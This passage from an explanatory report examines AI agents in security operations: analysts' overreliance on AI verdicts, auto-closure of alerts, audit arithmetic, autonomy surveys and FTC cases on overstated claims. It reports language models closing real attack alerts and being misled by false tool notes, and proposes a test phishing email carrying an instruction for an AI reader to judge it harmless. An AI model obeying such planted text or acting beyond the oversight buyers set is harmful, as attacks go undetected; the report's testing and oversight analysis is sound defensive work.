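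Other studies have found people and AI models more wary of alarms than of reassurance. Lee and See cite an experiment in which people were more cautious with automation that warned of a fault than with automation that indicated all was well. The analysts Banstola and colleagues studied overruled only malicious verdicts, though the benign ones may all have been right. When an analyst caught one invented detail, the researchers took it as a sign that analysts stayed vigilant, but nobody can count the invented details that analysts missed.

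### Whether the analysts were wrong to agree

Following a benign verdict was not necessarily careless. Imagine that an email labelled benign looks suspicious to an analyst. Only 5% of the emails with that label were attacks. The control group called 83% of such attacks malicious, but also 35% of the harmless emails. The chance that this email is an attack is therefore

(0.05 × 0.83) ÷ (0.05 × 0.83 + 0.95 × 0.35) = 11%

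Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, give a rule for what to do next. An analyst should escalate when the chance of an attack is at least

cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed attack)

Bono's scoring penalized a missed attack four times as heavily as a false alarm, which puts the threshold for escalating at 20%. To earn the most points, an analyst should have accepted the agent's verdict. Chowdhury and Tanvir tested their rule in a simulation that penalized a missed attack ten times as heavily as a false alarm. That ratio lowers the threshold to 9%, so the analyst should escalate the same email.

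The calculation assumes that all suspicious emails are equally suspicious, which real ones aren't. But it shows that the trial can't distinguish automation bias from a sensible response to the stated accuracy and the pay, and how a habit that earns money in an experiment can be dangerous in a SOC where missed attacks do more harm.

### Closing benign verdicts without review

Bono concludes that the agent should close the emails it judges benign, as the product already does, because people who review them mostly agree with it. If a company's employees report 1,000 emails, 118 of them malicious, an agent with 80% precision and recall flags 118 emails, of which 94 are attacks, and judges the other 882 benign. At the speeds in the trial, analysts would need about five and a half hours to review the flagged emails and 26 hours to review the rest, so closing the rest automatically saves 26 hours.

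However, those 882 emails include 24 attacks. The aware analysts still caught 54% of the planted misses, even though the benign verdicts swayed them. At that rate, analysts would catch 13 of the 24 attacks, while auto-closure would catch none. With auto-closure, the company would detect 70% of its attacks instead of 81%. Each extra detection from analyst review would take two hours of an analyst's time.

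Many companies would pay two hours' wages to catch a phishing attack, since a single stolen password can let an intruder redirect a payroll. But if the agent missed only 2% of attacks, reviewers would work about 20 hours for each attack they caught, and they could probably spend that time better elsewhere. So Bono's advice suits a very accurate agent better than the one in his calculations. The agent's perfect score on the original emails doesn't establish that level of accuracy, because an agent that missed 20% of attacks would still catch 11 out of 11 about one time in twelve. Bono does expect later versions to do better.

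His argument from agreement is also weaker than it sounds. Reviewers should agree with the agent when it is right, and it was right on 19 of every 20 benign verdicts. Reviews are useful for catching the one that is wrong, and more than half of the reviewers disagreed with the agent in those cases.

Auto-closure can do much more harm than this in other settings. In one set of simulations in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, a language model received every alert. The model closed about 90% of the false alarms, but it also closed 21 to 31 of the 59 alerts that showed an attack. As a result, 12 to 17 of the 39 attacks that the detection software had caught had no open alert for an analyst to find.

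### Reviewing a sample with the verdict hidden

In the trial, the control group caught 83% of the attacks that the agent wrongly cleared, compared with 54% in the aware group. The clearest difference between the groups is that the control group never saw the agent's verdict. As a compromise, a SOC could let the agent close emails it judges benign but send a random sample to analysts without its verdicts. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, cite research in which asking people to decide before they saw an AI's recommendation reduced overreliance.

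A small sample won't stop many attacks. If the company reviews 5% of its closed emails, or 44 out of each 882, it will see about one of the 24 attacks among them. The sample is more useful as a measurement:

attacks the agent closed = attacks found in the sample ÷ (share sampled × share the reviewers catch)

If reviewers find ten attacks after 10,000 reported emails, the estimate is 10 ÷ (0.05 × 0.83), or about 240. The company would then know that its agent is missing a fifth of all attacks, which it would not have learned from ordinary experience.

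The method needs a few precautions. Reviewers who know that every email in the sample was closed will guess the verdict, so the SOC should mix in some that the agent flagged. It should also plant known attacks to measure what share its reviewers catch. Someone also has to recheck every email the reviewers call malicious, because analysts in the control group wrongly flagged 35% of harmless emails. In this example, that rate would add about 150 false alarms to the ten real attacks.

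Using a second AI for the review doesn't remove the problem. Liu and Gao gave eleven configurations of language models program code to check for security flaws, along with notes that supposedly came from an analysis tool. A false note that a safety check was present lowered detection of real flaws by up to 19 points. False notes that a check was missing never significantly lowered accuracy, because the models looked for the check and found it. Telling the models to be sceptical did not reliably help. One model's accuracy under false assurances rose by 12 points when a separate step first verified each note and showed the model which ones had failed. A second model gained less, and its gain could have been due to chance.

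### What product names do

Microsoft's trial tested verdicts whose accuracy the analysts knew. Participants read no advertisements, and the aware group received a more honest statement of accuracy than most buyers do. Evidence on the effect of calling a product autonomous therefore has to come from other research, most of it on cars.

Many new cars can steer and control their own speed on some roads, but the driver must stay alert and ready to take over. *What's in a name?* (Teoh, 2020) reports a telephone survey of 2,005 drivers, each of whom was asked about two of five such systems, chosen at random. For every behaviour in the survey, drivers were most likely to think it safe when the system was called Autopilot, the name Tesla uses. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which ran the survey, found that 48% thought it safe to take their hands off the wheel with Autopilot. The figure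 was 33% for Nissan's ProPilot Assist and 21% for Traffic Jam Assist, a name used by Audi and Acura, according to Car Throttle's *Using Names Like 'Autopilot' For Assistance Systems Is Misleading, Survey Suggests*.

Tesla told Digital Trends that the survey did not represent Tesla owners or people with experience with Autopilot. This is true, but the survey does show what a name suggests to someone who knows little else about the product. An executive reading a sales page is often in that position.

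Surveys of experienced users can't isolate the effect of a system's name. *Habits, attitudes, and expectations of regular users of partial driving automation systems* (2024) covers about 600 people who regularly used Autopilot, ProPilot Assist or General Motors' Super Cruise. Autopilot and Super Cruise users were especially likely to report taking their hands off the wheel or their eyes off the road. In *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving*, IIHS says that design and marketing probably contributed, but that demographics may have too. Drivers also chose their own cars, and General Motors sells Super Cruise as a hands-free system.

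Singer and Jenness ran an experiment that avoids these problems. They trained 90 people to use a real driver-assistance system under one of two invented names. Half learned about "AutonoDrive" from material that emphasised what it could do, and the other half learned about "DriveAssist" from material that emphasised its limits and the driver's responsibility. Both versions contained the same basic safety information. Everyone then drove the same car on a motorway for about 35 minutes.

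All but two of the 90 participants understood that they had to keep paying attention. Yet early in the drive, the AutonoDrive group had their hands away from the wheel 81% of the time, compared with 61% for the DriveAssist group. The system allowed hands-free driving, so this was a sign of confidence, not misuse. More worrying, only 44% of the AutonoDrive group knew after the drive that the system did not respond to cars beside them, compared with 84% of the DriveAssist group.

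The drive did little to correct people's beliefs, and some beliefs became less accurate. Before it, 27% of the DriveAssist group wrongly believed the system would slow down for a tight curve if the set speed was too high, and afterwards 62% did. They had spent half an hour in a car that drove well and had never seen it fail in that way. The two groups' beliefs about avoiding collisions also moved closer together, but mainly because the cautious group became more confident.

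Near the middle of the route, the system unexpectedly gave control back to the driver. In the AutonoDrive group, 23% took more than five seconds to take the wheel, compared with 6% in the other group. However, the groups did not differ significantly in the researchers' test for slow responses, which used a four-second limit. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the name from that of the training material, because the two changed together.

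Singer and Jenness describe a German simulator study in which some drivers had read material that promoted trust in an automated car and others had read material that lowered it. Those in the first group looked away from the road for longer, responded more slowly in an emergency and were more likely to crash.

### "AI employee" or "AI tool"

The closest experiment on an AI product at work used office documents. In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) asked 813 managers in finance and human resources to check the same five documents, which contained planted errors. The researchers told some managers that they had used an AI tool to draft the documents, and others that the drafts came from an AI employee called ALEX-3 or a human employee called Alex.

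Across all the managers, the "AI employee" label made no significant difference to any of the main results. But among managers whose companies already listed AI agents on their organisation charts, about 23% of those in the initial survey, the label lowered a combined score for finding errors and avoiding false alarms from 0.44 to about 0.37, a drop of 16%. These managers also held themselves less responsible and the AI more responsible. According to the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Adding AI to the Org Chart*, one manager said that when something goes wrong, people at the company ask why Kevin, an AI agent, made a mistake.

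This result is easy to overstate. The managers with AI on their charts worked at different kinds of companies from the rest, and only about 60 of them saw each label. They were also more likely to ask for an additional review, so they handed others some of the checking they didn't do themselves. The consultancy BCG, where several of the researchers work, published a summary of their article, *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (Kropp, Bedard and colleagues, 2026). The summary reports that managers found 18% fewer errors when AI "was framed as an employee", but it doesn't mention the subgroup or the lack of an effect overall.

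### How far this applies to security analysts

No published experiment appears to have given security analysts the same product under different names. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) studied SOC practitioners, who worried more about overreliance than about invented facts. It proposes comparing senior and junior analysts with and without AI under time pressure. That would be useful, but it would test the product's output rather than its marketing.

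Researchers could reuse Bono's design to test the effect of marketing. They would tell one group of analysts that an "autonomous SOC analyst" had judged the emails and another that a "triage assistant" had, with no accuracy figures for either. They would deliberately mark some attacks as safe and count how many each group caught. With one such attack per analyst, about 140 analysts in each group would usually be enough to detect an increase in missed attacks from 30% to 46% caused by the name.

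Until somebody runs such a test, the car studies support only the conclusion that a name suggesting autonomy can raise people's expectations and change what they do in their first hour with a product. The size of the effect probably doesn't carry over to security analysts, who are paid to be suspicious. Training may also make people less likely to follow a machine's bad advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares cadets at the US Military Academy with the general public on an identification task. When an AI gave wrong advice on easy cases, the cadets' odds of following it were about 60% lower than the public's, after adjusting for age, trust in AI and other differences. But the aware group in Microsoft's trial were professionals too, and they missed nearly half of the attacks that the agent had cleared.

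A product's label may also affect a SOC without influencing its analysts. An executive who reads "autonomous" on a sales page may decide how many analysts to employ or let the product close alerts, and even sceptical analysts can't check alerts that never reach them.

### When overselling leads to distrust

Exaggerated claims can also make people reject a product that works. Lee and See cite research in which people who expected perfect automation stopped using it once they found it made mistakes. Singer and Jenness describe a simulator study of 51 people who read one of three descriptions of adaptive cruise control. One was accurate, one left out the system's problems and one added problems it didn't have. The group that read the description without the problems started with high trust, but their trust fell with each drive and ended lower than in either other group.

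In a SOC, even an accurate claim can have this effect. Two-thirds of the malicious verdicts from the 98% accurate tool in the earlier example were false alarms. An analyst who has heard "98% accurate" will probably decide within a week that the product is broken, although it is performing as advertised. Parasuraman and Riley observed that false alarms commonly cause disuse, often because designers ignore the base rate when they set an alarm's sensitivity.

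Once people give up on a product, they may never learn that it has improved. Lee and See suggest this as one reason trust doesn't fully recover when a machine becomes more reliable, since operators who have switched to manual control no longer see how it performs. If a vendor released an update that fixed the fault behind most of a product's false alarms, analysts who delete its alerts unread wouldn't notice.

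An analyst who sees a product's false alarms learns to dismiss its malicious verdicts, including some that are right. The same analyst doesn't see the attacks the product misses, and so keeps trusting its benign verdicts. If a manager responds to complaints about false alarms by making the product less sensitive, it will raise fewer false alarms but miss more attacks, and everyone in the SOC will think it has improved.

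## How buyers decide what a product may do alone

Buyers determine how much an AI security product does without a person through the settings they choose. They set its sensitivity, which alerts it may close, which actions need approval, what it records, who can reverse its actions and what happens when it is unsure. Depending on these choices, a product sold as autonomous may only write reports for staff, or it may lock people out of their accounts without anyone's approval.

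### The settings a buyer controls

The *AI SOC Technoscope Series* (2026), by the research firm SACR, compared 18 products and advised buyers to grant authority for specific actions, and only where the evidence supports it. SACR found that investigating and summarising alerts had become common, but products were much less consistent at carrying out a response and confirming that it had worked.

For the suspicious login to the payroll clerk's account, a cautious buyer might choose the following.

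| Setting | Choice for the payroll login |
|---|---|
| Closing alerts | Close the alert only if the login came from the clerk's usual laptop |
| Approval | End the open sessions at once, but ask before disabling the account |
| Low confidence | Call the analyst on duty; if nobody answers within 15 minutes, end the sessions |
| Limit | Lock no more than five accounts an hour without a person's agreement |
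| Log | Record every search, including those that found nothing, the confidence score and the software version |
| Reversal | Let the help desk restore the account after phoning the clerk |

Buyers can easily overlook what a product does when nobody answers its request for approval. If it waits indefinitely and nobody is on duty at night, it won't act against an intruder until morning. If it goes ahead after 15 minutes, it is autonomous at night, even though the buyer chose "approval required".

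The hourly limit protects against a mistake that repeats. Suppose a faulty update makes the product classify every login as malicious, and 1,000 employees sign in between eight and nine. The product locks out five of them and alerts staff, instead of locking out all 1,000. The drawback is that an attacker who takes over 50 accounts at once will keep most of them until somebody lifts the limit.

### Automatic actions that caused outages

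On 21 April 2010, the antivirus company McAfee released an update that mistook an essential Windows XP file for a virus. The software quarantined the file without needing anyone's approval, and computers around the world lost their network connections or restarted repeatedly. Emergency rooms at some Rhode Island hospitals stopped treating patients without serious injuries. McAfee tested its updates before release, but said afterwards that a recent change to its testing had let this one through.

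Microsoft made a similar mistake on 13 January 2023. One of its Defender rules, meant to stop Office documents from running dangerous commands, began deleting the shortcuts people use to open programs. Customers lost shortcuts only if they had the rule in "block" mode rather than "audit" mode, which records what the rule would have blocked without blocking it.

An AI agent with permission to act on thousands of computers could repeat an error as fast as these two products did, though neither of them was an AI agent. In both cases, people had checked the rule in advance and left each action to the software. Asking a person to approve every quarantine would have exposed the mistakes early, but it would also make antivirus software nearly useless. Trying each update on a few computers first, or limiting the number of actions per hour, would have contained the damage and interfered much less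 with the software's work.

A faulty update, not a wrong verdict about an attack, caused the much larger CrowdStrike outage of July 2024. The update crashed the software and Windows with it, so no approval setting would have prevented the outage.

### How much autonomy buyers allow

Most buyers let AI products do far less than the advertisements suggest. The most detailed figures come from the survey by Kohgadai, whose employer, Prophet Security, paid for it. Among the roughly 100 teams already running AI, 57% have a person review every verdict before the alert is closed. With so few teams, the true share could easily be ten percentage points higher or lower.

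Of these teams, 13% allow only read-only triage, and 44% let the product recommend actions that a person then carries out. Another 30% let it carry out low-risk actions, and 13% also allow medium-risk ones. No team gave its product full autonomy. Vectra AI's *Agentic SOC explained*, a guide by another security vendor, cites the survey as showing that only 30% automate even low-risk actions. But the four groups add up to 100%, so that 30% excludes the teams that also allow medium-risk actions, and the correct figure is 43%.

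Three other surveys from 2026 give very different figures for what sounds like the same thing. *The State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (Darktrace, 2026) reports a survey of more than 1,500 people by Darktrace, which sells AI security software. *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, 2026) reports on 536 people surveyed by the SANS Institute, a security training company, with Backslash Security as a sponsor. Bromiley also works at Prophet Security. *Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC* (Kelly, 2026) covers a survey by the vendor Dropzone AI, published in November.

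| Survey | Who paid | Share reporting autonomy | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohgadai | Prophet Security | 43% of teams using AI | At least low-risk actions run automatically |
| Kelly | Dropzone AI | 39% of respondents | "Autonomous investigations" |
| Darktrace | Darktrace | 14% of respondents | AI in the SOC can act independently, including some repairs |
| Bromiley | SANS's sponsors, including Backslash | 7% of those using AI | AI for any security work runs "with very little oversight" |

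The wording of the survey questions explains much of the difference between their results. Suppose a team's product deletes phishing mail by itself but must ask before disabling an account. In Kohgadai's survey, this team would count as automating low-risk actions. Darktrace asked for one level of autonomy for the whole SOC, so the team would probably choose "medium", meaning that AI acts with human approval. The team could truthfully report autonomous investigations to Dropzone AI, because the product chooses its own searches, even if an analyst reviews every verdict. Dropzone AI's 39% is therefore compatible with Kohgadai's 57%.

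Adoption figures vary for similar reasons. Crowley (2026), in *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights*, found that 79% of 444 practitioners used AI or machine learning, but only 36% had made it a defined part of SOC operations. Vendors sponsor that survey too, and one of them, Dataminr (2026), distributes it under the same title. Dropzone AI's figure for AI in full production is 39%, and Kohgadai's for AI running in the SOC is 40%. So about two in five SOCs probably use AI routinely, and many more have analysts who use it informally. Bromiley's figure of 78% is also high because everyone sampled worked for an organisation that used AI or planned to.

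### Why practitioners hold back and adopt anyway

Interviews give a better idea of people's reasons. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, by Jonas Thurner and colleagues, reports interviews with 25 practitioners from 17 organisations, held between January 2025 and April 2026. The practitioners included analysts, engineers, managers and people who test defences, and the questions were mainly about general-purpose language models rather than vendors' security products.

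Most respondents valued the models for writing reports and summarising news about threats, but a majority rejected them for core decisions such as detecting attacks and analysing incidents. Many blamed missing information more than the models themselves. One manager's model kept flagging the nightly backups as data theft because it had no information showing that large encrypted transfers at night were normal there.

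One analyst thought automatic responses were too risky, while another thought delay was worse, since an administrator can unlock a wrongly locked account the next day. The security chief of a company with more than 150,000 employees had already automated the triage of "impossible traveller" alerts, which appear when one account signs in from two distant places in less time than it takes to travel between them.

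Over-reliance received the highest risk rating in almost every interview, mainly because it could lead to missed attacks. One manager expected people to keep skipping reviews because the model had been right so far, until it was making decisions nobody had agreed to let it make. A few practitioners admitted they didn't always check the model's output.

The 57% in Kohgadai's survey may therefore reflect organisations' rules more than what they do in practice. The median organisation in the survey receives about 100 alerts a day, so spending two minutes reviewing each verdict would take a little over three hours. At 1,000 alerts a day, it would take 33 hours, or a full working day for four analysts.

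Many of the 25 were adopting language models despite these worries because they felt competitors and attackers left them no choice. An engineer said of the pressure, "There's no turning back now." Their safeguards lagged behind adoption. Nearly all mentioned letting a model look up the organisation's own documents before it answers, but only one reported doing so.

The ranking of risks needs some caution, because the researchers asked people to rate a list of five that already included over-reliance. Many also raised, without prompting, the danger of an attacker manipulating the model itself. Some interviews also took place well before the current models came out. Complaints about missing context will probably outlast complaints about the models' abilities, since even a better model can't account for a backup schedule that nobody has given it.

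### Whether buyers believe the marketing

Judging by the settings they choose, most buyers don't believe a product can safely run a SOC alone. A security team at a large online platform told the 2026 Black Hat conference that it had "abandoned unconstrained agent autonomy" in favour of an agent with fixed limits, according to Vectra AI.

Buyers can be cautious about a product for reasons other than doubts about its accuracy. In Kohgadai's survey, people named data privacy (44%) and a lack of explanations (41%) as barriers to AI more often than accuracy (32%). A buyer may accept that a product is accurate but still refuse to let it disable accounts if it can't explain why.

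Many buyers trust vendors on matters they could check. In Bromiley's survey, 69% of organisations assessed the AI risks of their suppliers, yet 47% trusted vendors to manage those risks without an audit, up from 27% a year earlier. In Kohgadai's survey, 19% of teams using AI relied on the vendor's accuracy figures as one of their checks. In Darktrace's survey, 18% of security chiefs reported that AI could act independently, compared with 9% of threat analysts.

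Buyers are more skeptical of the claim that a product needs no supervision than of the numbers behind it, but few have the measurements to know whether they are skeptical enough. Only 25% of Bromiley's respondents track recall, the share of real threats a tool detects, while 45% track savings in time and cost. About two-thirds said an AI security tool had misled their team at least once in the past year, but they could report only the mistakes they noticed.

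The teams that do compare verdicts have good reason to keep reviewing them. In Kohgadai's survey, only 30% of teams using AI said its verdicts matched an experienced analyst's at least 90% of the time. If a product agrees with analysts on 80 of 100 alerts a day, somebody needs to check the other 20, but nobody knows in advance which ones they are.

### Auditing closed alerts

Reviewing a random sample of closed alerts also lets a buyer check a vendor's claim about missed attacks. Suppose a share m of all closed alerts are really attacks. The chance that a random sample of n contains none of them is (1 − m)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the largest plausible m, by the same rule as for a laboratory test with no misses:

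m ≈ 3 ÷ n

This is the 95% upper bound. In the SOC with 1,000 alerts and 10 attacks a day, a product closes about 990 alerts a day, so the bound corresponds to the following numbers of missed attacks.

| Closed alerts audited, with no attack found | Attacks the product may still miss each day | Catch rate the audit supports |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 9.9 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 1 | 90% |
| 15,000 | 0.2 | 98% |
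| 30,000 | 0.1 | 99% |

Three hundred clean audits sound reassuring but are worth almost nothing here. A program that closed every alert without looking would pass that audit about one time in 20. Even 3,000 clean audits leave room for one missed attack a day. For any SOC, the number needed is roughly

n = 3 × alerts closed ÷ (attacks × acceptable miss rate)

For a 98% catch rate, this gives 3 × 990 ÷ (10 × 0.02), or about 15,000 audits. At five minutes each, they would take 1,250 hours and cost $75,000 at $60 an hour. An analyst who spends only five minutes on an audit may also repeat the product's mistake. The average investigation in Kohgadai's survey takes about 75 minutes, and at that pace 15,000 audits would take one analyst nine years.

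Reviewers miss some attacks too. In Microsoft's trial, analysts without the AI's verdicts recognised 83% of the attacks they saw. If the buyer's reviewers do the same, the buyer needs about 18,000 audits instead of 15,000.

A single missed attack doesn't prove the claim false, either. If a product catches exactly 98% of attacks, an audit of 15,000 closures will find three misses on average, and only one such audit in 20 will find none. Finding one miss raises the upper bound from 3 ÷ n to about 4.7 ÷ n, which still supports a catch rate of 97%.

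Spot checks are far too small for this purpose. In Kohgadai's survey, 40% of teams using AI had senior analysts check a sample of verdicts. A team that checks ten closures a day needs four years to reach 15,000, and the vendor will have changed the product many times by then. Spot checks can still find common errors, such as closing every alert from a server whose logs the product can't read.

### Planting attacks

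Random audits take a lot of work because nearly every closed alert is harmless. A buyer can instead carry out attacks on its own systems and count how many the product fails to detect or closes as harmless. The same arithmetic applies, but every case is now an attack, so showing that the miss rate is at most 2% requires only 3 ÷ 0.02, or 150, attacks with no misses, which is a hundredth of the number of audits.

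The 150 attacks must differ from each other. If a tester runs one password spray against 150 accounts, the product will probably catch all of them or none, so the buyer learns about only one attack. The product also shouldn't be able to recognise the test, as it might if a clerk's account is called "test-payroll" and never receives mail. The vendor shouldn't know the date of the test, because it could have staff watching that day.

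Planted attacks test how well the product handles attacks the buyer thought of. Random audits can find attacks the buyer didn't think of, so a sensible buyer uses both. It might plant 15 varied attacks a month and audit 50 closed alerts a week, with 25 chosen at random and 25 from those the product was least sure about. The buyer should calculate the error rate separately for each group, because the uncertain alerts are not representative of the rest.

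### Pilots on the buyer's own data

Buyers can test a product in a pilot before giving it permission to act. In shadow mode, the product reads live alerts and records its verdicts, while analysts handle the same alerts without seeing those verdicts. In an interview for Help Net Security's *The best defense against AI attacks*, Bromiley recommended running systems in parallel long enough to see where they drift. In his survey, 41% of practitioners ran AI alongside their older systems as a check.

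Shadow mode also lets a buyer estimate how many attacks both sides missed. Suppose analysts find 200 attack alerts in a month, the product finds 240, and 160 are on both lists. The product found 160 of the analysts' 200, or 80%. If it is equally good at finding the rest, its 240 are 80% of the total:

total attacks ≈ 200 × 240 ÷ 160 = 300

The analysts' and the product's lists together contain 280 different attacks out of an estimated 300, so about 20 are on neither list. Biologists use this method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch, mark and release some fish, then check how many in the next catch are marked. The method underestimates the total if analysts and the product miss the same kinds of attack, which is likely if the vendor trained the product on analysts' decisions.

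A pilot should last long enough for the buyer's environment to change. The buyer's guide that SC Media describes recommends testing whether a product still works after such changes and when attackers try to deceive it. To test this, a buyer could move a group of employees to a new login system, or add a sentence to a phishing email instructing an AI reader to judge the email harmless.

Small buyers will struggle to collect enough alerts to prove much about a product. An organisation with 100 alerts a day and one attack among them needs the same 15,000 audits as the larger SOC, but would take five months to close that many alerts. A 30-day pilot would include about 30 attacks, and a product that caught all of them might still miss one in ten over the long run.

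The safest place for such a buyer to start is with alerts that nobody reads. The average organisation in Kohgadai's survey leaves 28% of its alerts uninvestigated, and 60% of respondents said that at least one such alert had later turned out to matter. In the SOC with 1,000 alerts a day, that would be 280 alerts, containing about three attacks if attacks are spread evenly. Even a product that misses a fifth of attacks would find more than two of the three on average. Because nobody was reading these alerts, using the product would not reduce oversight, provided that analysts have time to deal with what it flags.

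### Contracts and warranties

Buyers can also use a pilot's results to set contract terms. The contract should state the catch rate the buyer relied on and how to measure it, for instance with attacks that the buyer plants each quarter. It should also require the vendor to give notice before changing the model or its confidence thresholds, so that the buyer can return the product to shadow mode and retest it.

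The usual remedy for a broken promise is a credit against the fee, which rarely covers the buyer's loss. If the product costs $200,000 a year, a 10% credit is worth $20,000, while an intruder who redirects one month's salaries could take far more. The right to cancel and get a refund for the rest of the term is more valuable, because the vendor could then lose the customer. A buyer without the bargaining power to get either can ask for a shorter contract.

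Some vendors offer a warranty that pays out when the product fails. In 2016 SentinelOne began promising customers $1,000 for each computer that ransomware damaged despite its software, up to $1 million per company. A warranty like this can be the costly signal that Schneier found missing from the security market. If a warranty pays $1 million per claim and one customer in 1,000 claims each year, it costs the vendor $1,000 per customer annually, but at one claim per 20 customers the cost rises to $50,000, which the maker of a bad product can't afford.

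That reasoning fails if the vendor can refuse most claims. A buyer should check whether the warranty covers wrongful lockouts and attacks whose alerts the product wrongly closed, what evidence the buyer must produce, and which settings the warranty requires. If the vendor pays only when automatic blocking is on, a buyer that insists on approving every action against payroll accounts has no cover for those accounts.

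## What regulators have done about false claims

A buyer who can't negotiate a warranty may hope that a regulator will stop the vendor from making false claims. Regulators have acted against sellers of weapons scanners, facial recognition, AI telephone agents and cars for overstating what their products could do. As of early December 2026, no regulator appears to have acted on a claim of autonomy for a cybersecurity product. But much of the same law covers cybersecurity products, so these cases show what their vendors could face.

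### Evidence before advertising

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces Section 5 of the FTC Act, the main US law against deceptive business practices. The FTC (1984) explained in a policy statement that a company needs a "reasonable basis" for a factual claim before publishing it. Lawyers call this evidence substantiation. When a vendor advertises that its product catches 98% of attacks, buyers assume that somebody has tested this, and they would rely on the figure less if they knew it was untested. A vendor that publishes the figure without substantiation breaks the law even if the figure later turns out to be right.

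The evidence a vendor needs depends on the claim. A vendor that writes "tests prove" must have tests that prove the claim. If an advertisement doesn't suggest a particular kind of evidence, the FTC considers the type of claim and product, the harm if the claim is false, the benefit if it is true, the cost of gathering evidence, and how much evidence experts think is reasonable.

Most of these factors favor requiring strong evidence for a claim that a product can safely close alerts alone. If the claim is false, an intruder could stay in a company's payroll system for months. Vendors can afford this evidence, since 150 varied attacks on a test network would be enough to support a 98% catch rate if the product missed none. Expert opinion is more favorable to the vendor, because there is no agreed way to test a SOC product's autonomy. A vendor could argue that agreement with its own analysts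 was the best measure available.

The FTC may consider later evidence when it decides whether to sue. If a vendor advertises 98% in January without having tested the product, it breaks the rule even if a good test in June confirms the figure. The FTC would often not sue in that case, but it would be much more likely to if the June test showed 80%.

Vendors are also responsible for what they imply. Under another FTC policy statement, from 1983, the agency judges an advertisement by how a reasonable member of its intended audience would understand it. A vendor could argue that security chiefs know "autonomous" usually means "within set limits". That defence would be weaker if the vendor had written "no human involvement", or had aimed the advertisement at executives who never see an alert. Vague praise, such as "the future of security", needs no evidence because it doesn't state a fact.

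### Organisations as consumers

Many consumer protection laws cover only individuals, but vendors sell SOC products to organisations. Mondaq's *The FTC Thinks B2B Customers Are Consumers* explains that Section 5 of the FTC Act covers organisations too. In 2008, a federal court in Illinois rejected the finance company IFC Credit's argument that small businesses and religious organisations were not consumers under the Act.

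The FTC has used this power often in recent AI cases. The law firm DLA Piper's article *FTC AI-washing action underscores enforcement in business-to-business context* (2026) counts 13 FTC cases since 2024 against companies that allegedly overstated their AI. Seven of the last eight involved claims made to other businesses. The customers have often been small firms. Section 5 also protects a bank with its own security team and lawyers, though the bank would be a less sympathetic victim.

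### Evolv's weapons scanners

In November 2024 the FTC brought and settled a case against Evolv Technologies, whose Express scanners screen people for weapons as they walk through. The task is similar to alert triage because nearly everyone is harmless, the scanner has to pick out the few who aren't, and staff check the alarms. Schools made up half of Evolv's business, and its scanners were in more than 800 schools across 40 states.

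According to the FTC, Evolv claimed that Express would detect all weapons, ignore harmless belongings, and be faster and more accurate than metal detectors. Evolv also claimed that schools would need fewer staff, cutting labour costs by 70%.

The FTC alleged that Evolv's scanners missed weapons in several schools while raising alarms about laptops, binders and water bottles. In October 2022 a student brought a seven-inch knife through a scanner and used it to stab another student. School officials then made the scanners more sensitive, and the false alarm rate rose to 50%, double the previous rate, according to Gizmodo's *Feds Say Evolv Is Over Hyping AI Tech in Gun Detectors*. The article also reports that a scanner missed an off-duty police officer's weapon but flagged a lunchbox.

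This shows how a claim about accuracy and a claim about labour can depend on the same setting. If 1,000 students arrive in the hour before school and each false alarm takes a member of staff 30 seconds to check, the school needs about two people for the checks at a 25% false alarm rate and about four at 50%. The school can choose a setting that needs fewer staff or one that catches more knives, but an advertisement that promises both may be combining results from two settings. The confidence threshold in a SOC product creates the same problem.

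Evolv released a more sensitive setting in 2023, but told customers that it would still miss some knives, raise more false alarms and perhaps require more staff. The company also advised schools to add conveyor belts so that staff could divert harmless items by hand. The FTC argued that this made the system more like the cheaper metal detectors it was supposed to improve on.

The FTC also challenged Evolv for advertising a test report by the National Center for Spectator Sports Safety and Security as the work of a "fully independent third party". It alleged that Evolv had helped to design the experiment, worked with the centre to remove negative information from the report, and sponsored lunches at the centre's conferences. Dropzone AI also used the word "independent" for a study it had openly commissioned, though nobody has accused it of removing bad results. Under the FTC's reasoning, a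 vendor that hid its influence over a test could be liable for calling the test "independent" even if the numbers were right.

### What the Evolv order requires

A magistrate judge signed the agreed order on 5 December 2024 without a trial, so none of these allegations is a court finding. Evolv neither admitted nor denied them. The order's terms appear in the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024).

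Evolv may no longer make certain kinds of claim unless they are not misleading and it already has competent and reliable evidence that they are true. The order lists ten kinds:

- detecting weapons
- ignoring harmless items
- doing both at once
- ignoring harmless items without making visitors empty their pockets or bags
- accuracy
- false alarm rates
- screening speed
- labour costs
- testing and its results
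- any other important aspect of performance, including the use of AI

Evolv can still advertise a labour saving if it has measured one. The evidence must come from qualified people working objectively, using methods their profession accepts as reliable. The order also covers claims Evolv makes through a product's name. A security vendor under a similar order would need evidence for naming a product "autonomous analyst", even if it never used the phrase in a sentence.

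Some schools that had signed contracts with Evolv between 1 April 2022 and 30 June 2023 also gained the right to cancel them within 60 days of receiving a notice from the company. A school that cancelled would owe nothing for the rest of the contract but would get no refund for the time already past. For example, a school that signed a four-year contract at $100,000 a year in September 2022 and left at the end of 2024 would save about $167,000 but would not recover the $233,000 for the first 28 months.

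The right did not extend to schools that had run a pilot of at least 30 days, had bought 15 or more scanners, or had bought and deployed additional scanners more than 45 days after first using one. The order doesn't give a reason, but these schools had a better chance than others to find out how well the scanners worked or to negotiate. Pilots are still worth running for security buyers, but a buyer who runs one may find it harder to claim later that an advertisement was misleading.

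The dates also excluded more recent customers. Government Technology reported that Baltimore's public schools signed a four-year, $5.46 million contract in 2024, while the FTC was still investigating Evolv.

### Ferguson's view of the FTC's powers

All five commissioners voted for the case, but they disagreed about the right to cancel. In *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, Holyoak (2024) supported the complaint but not that remedy. She considered it a form of rescission (undoing a contract) and argued that the FTC could not obtain it under the section of the law it was using.

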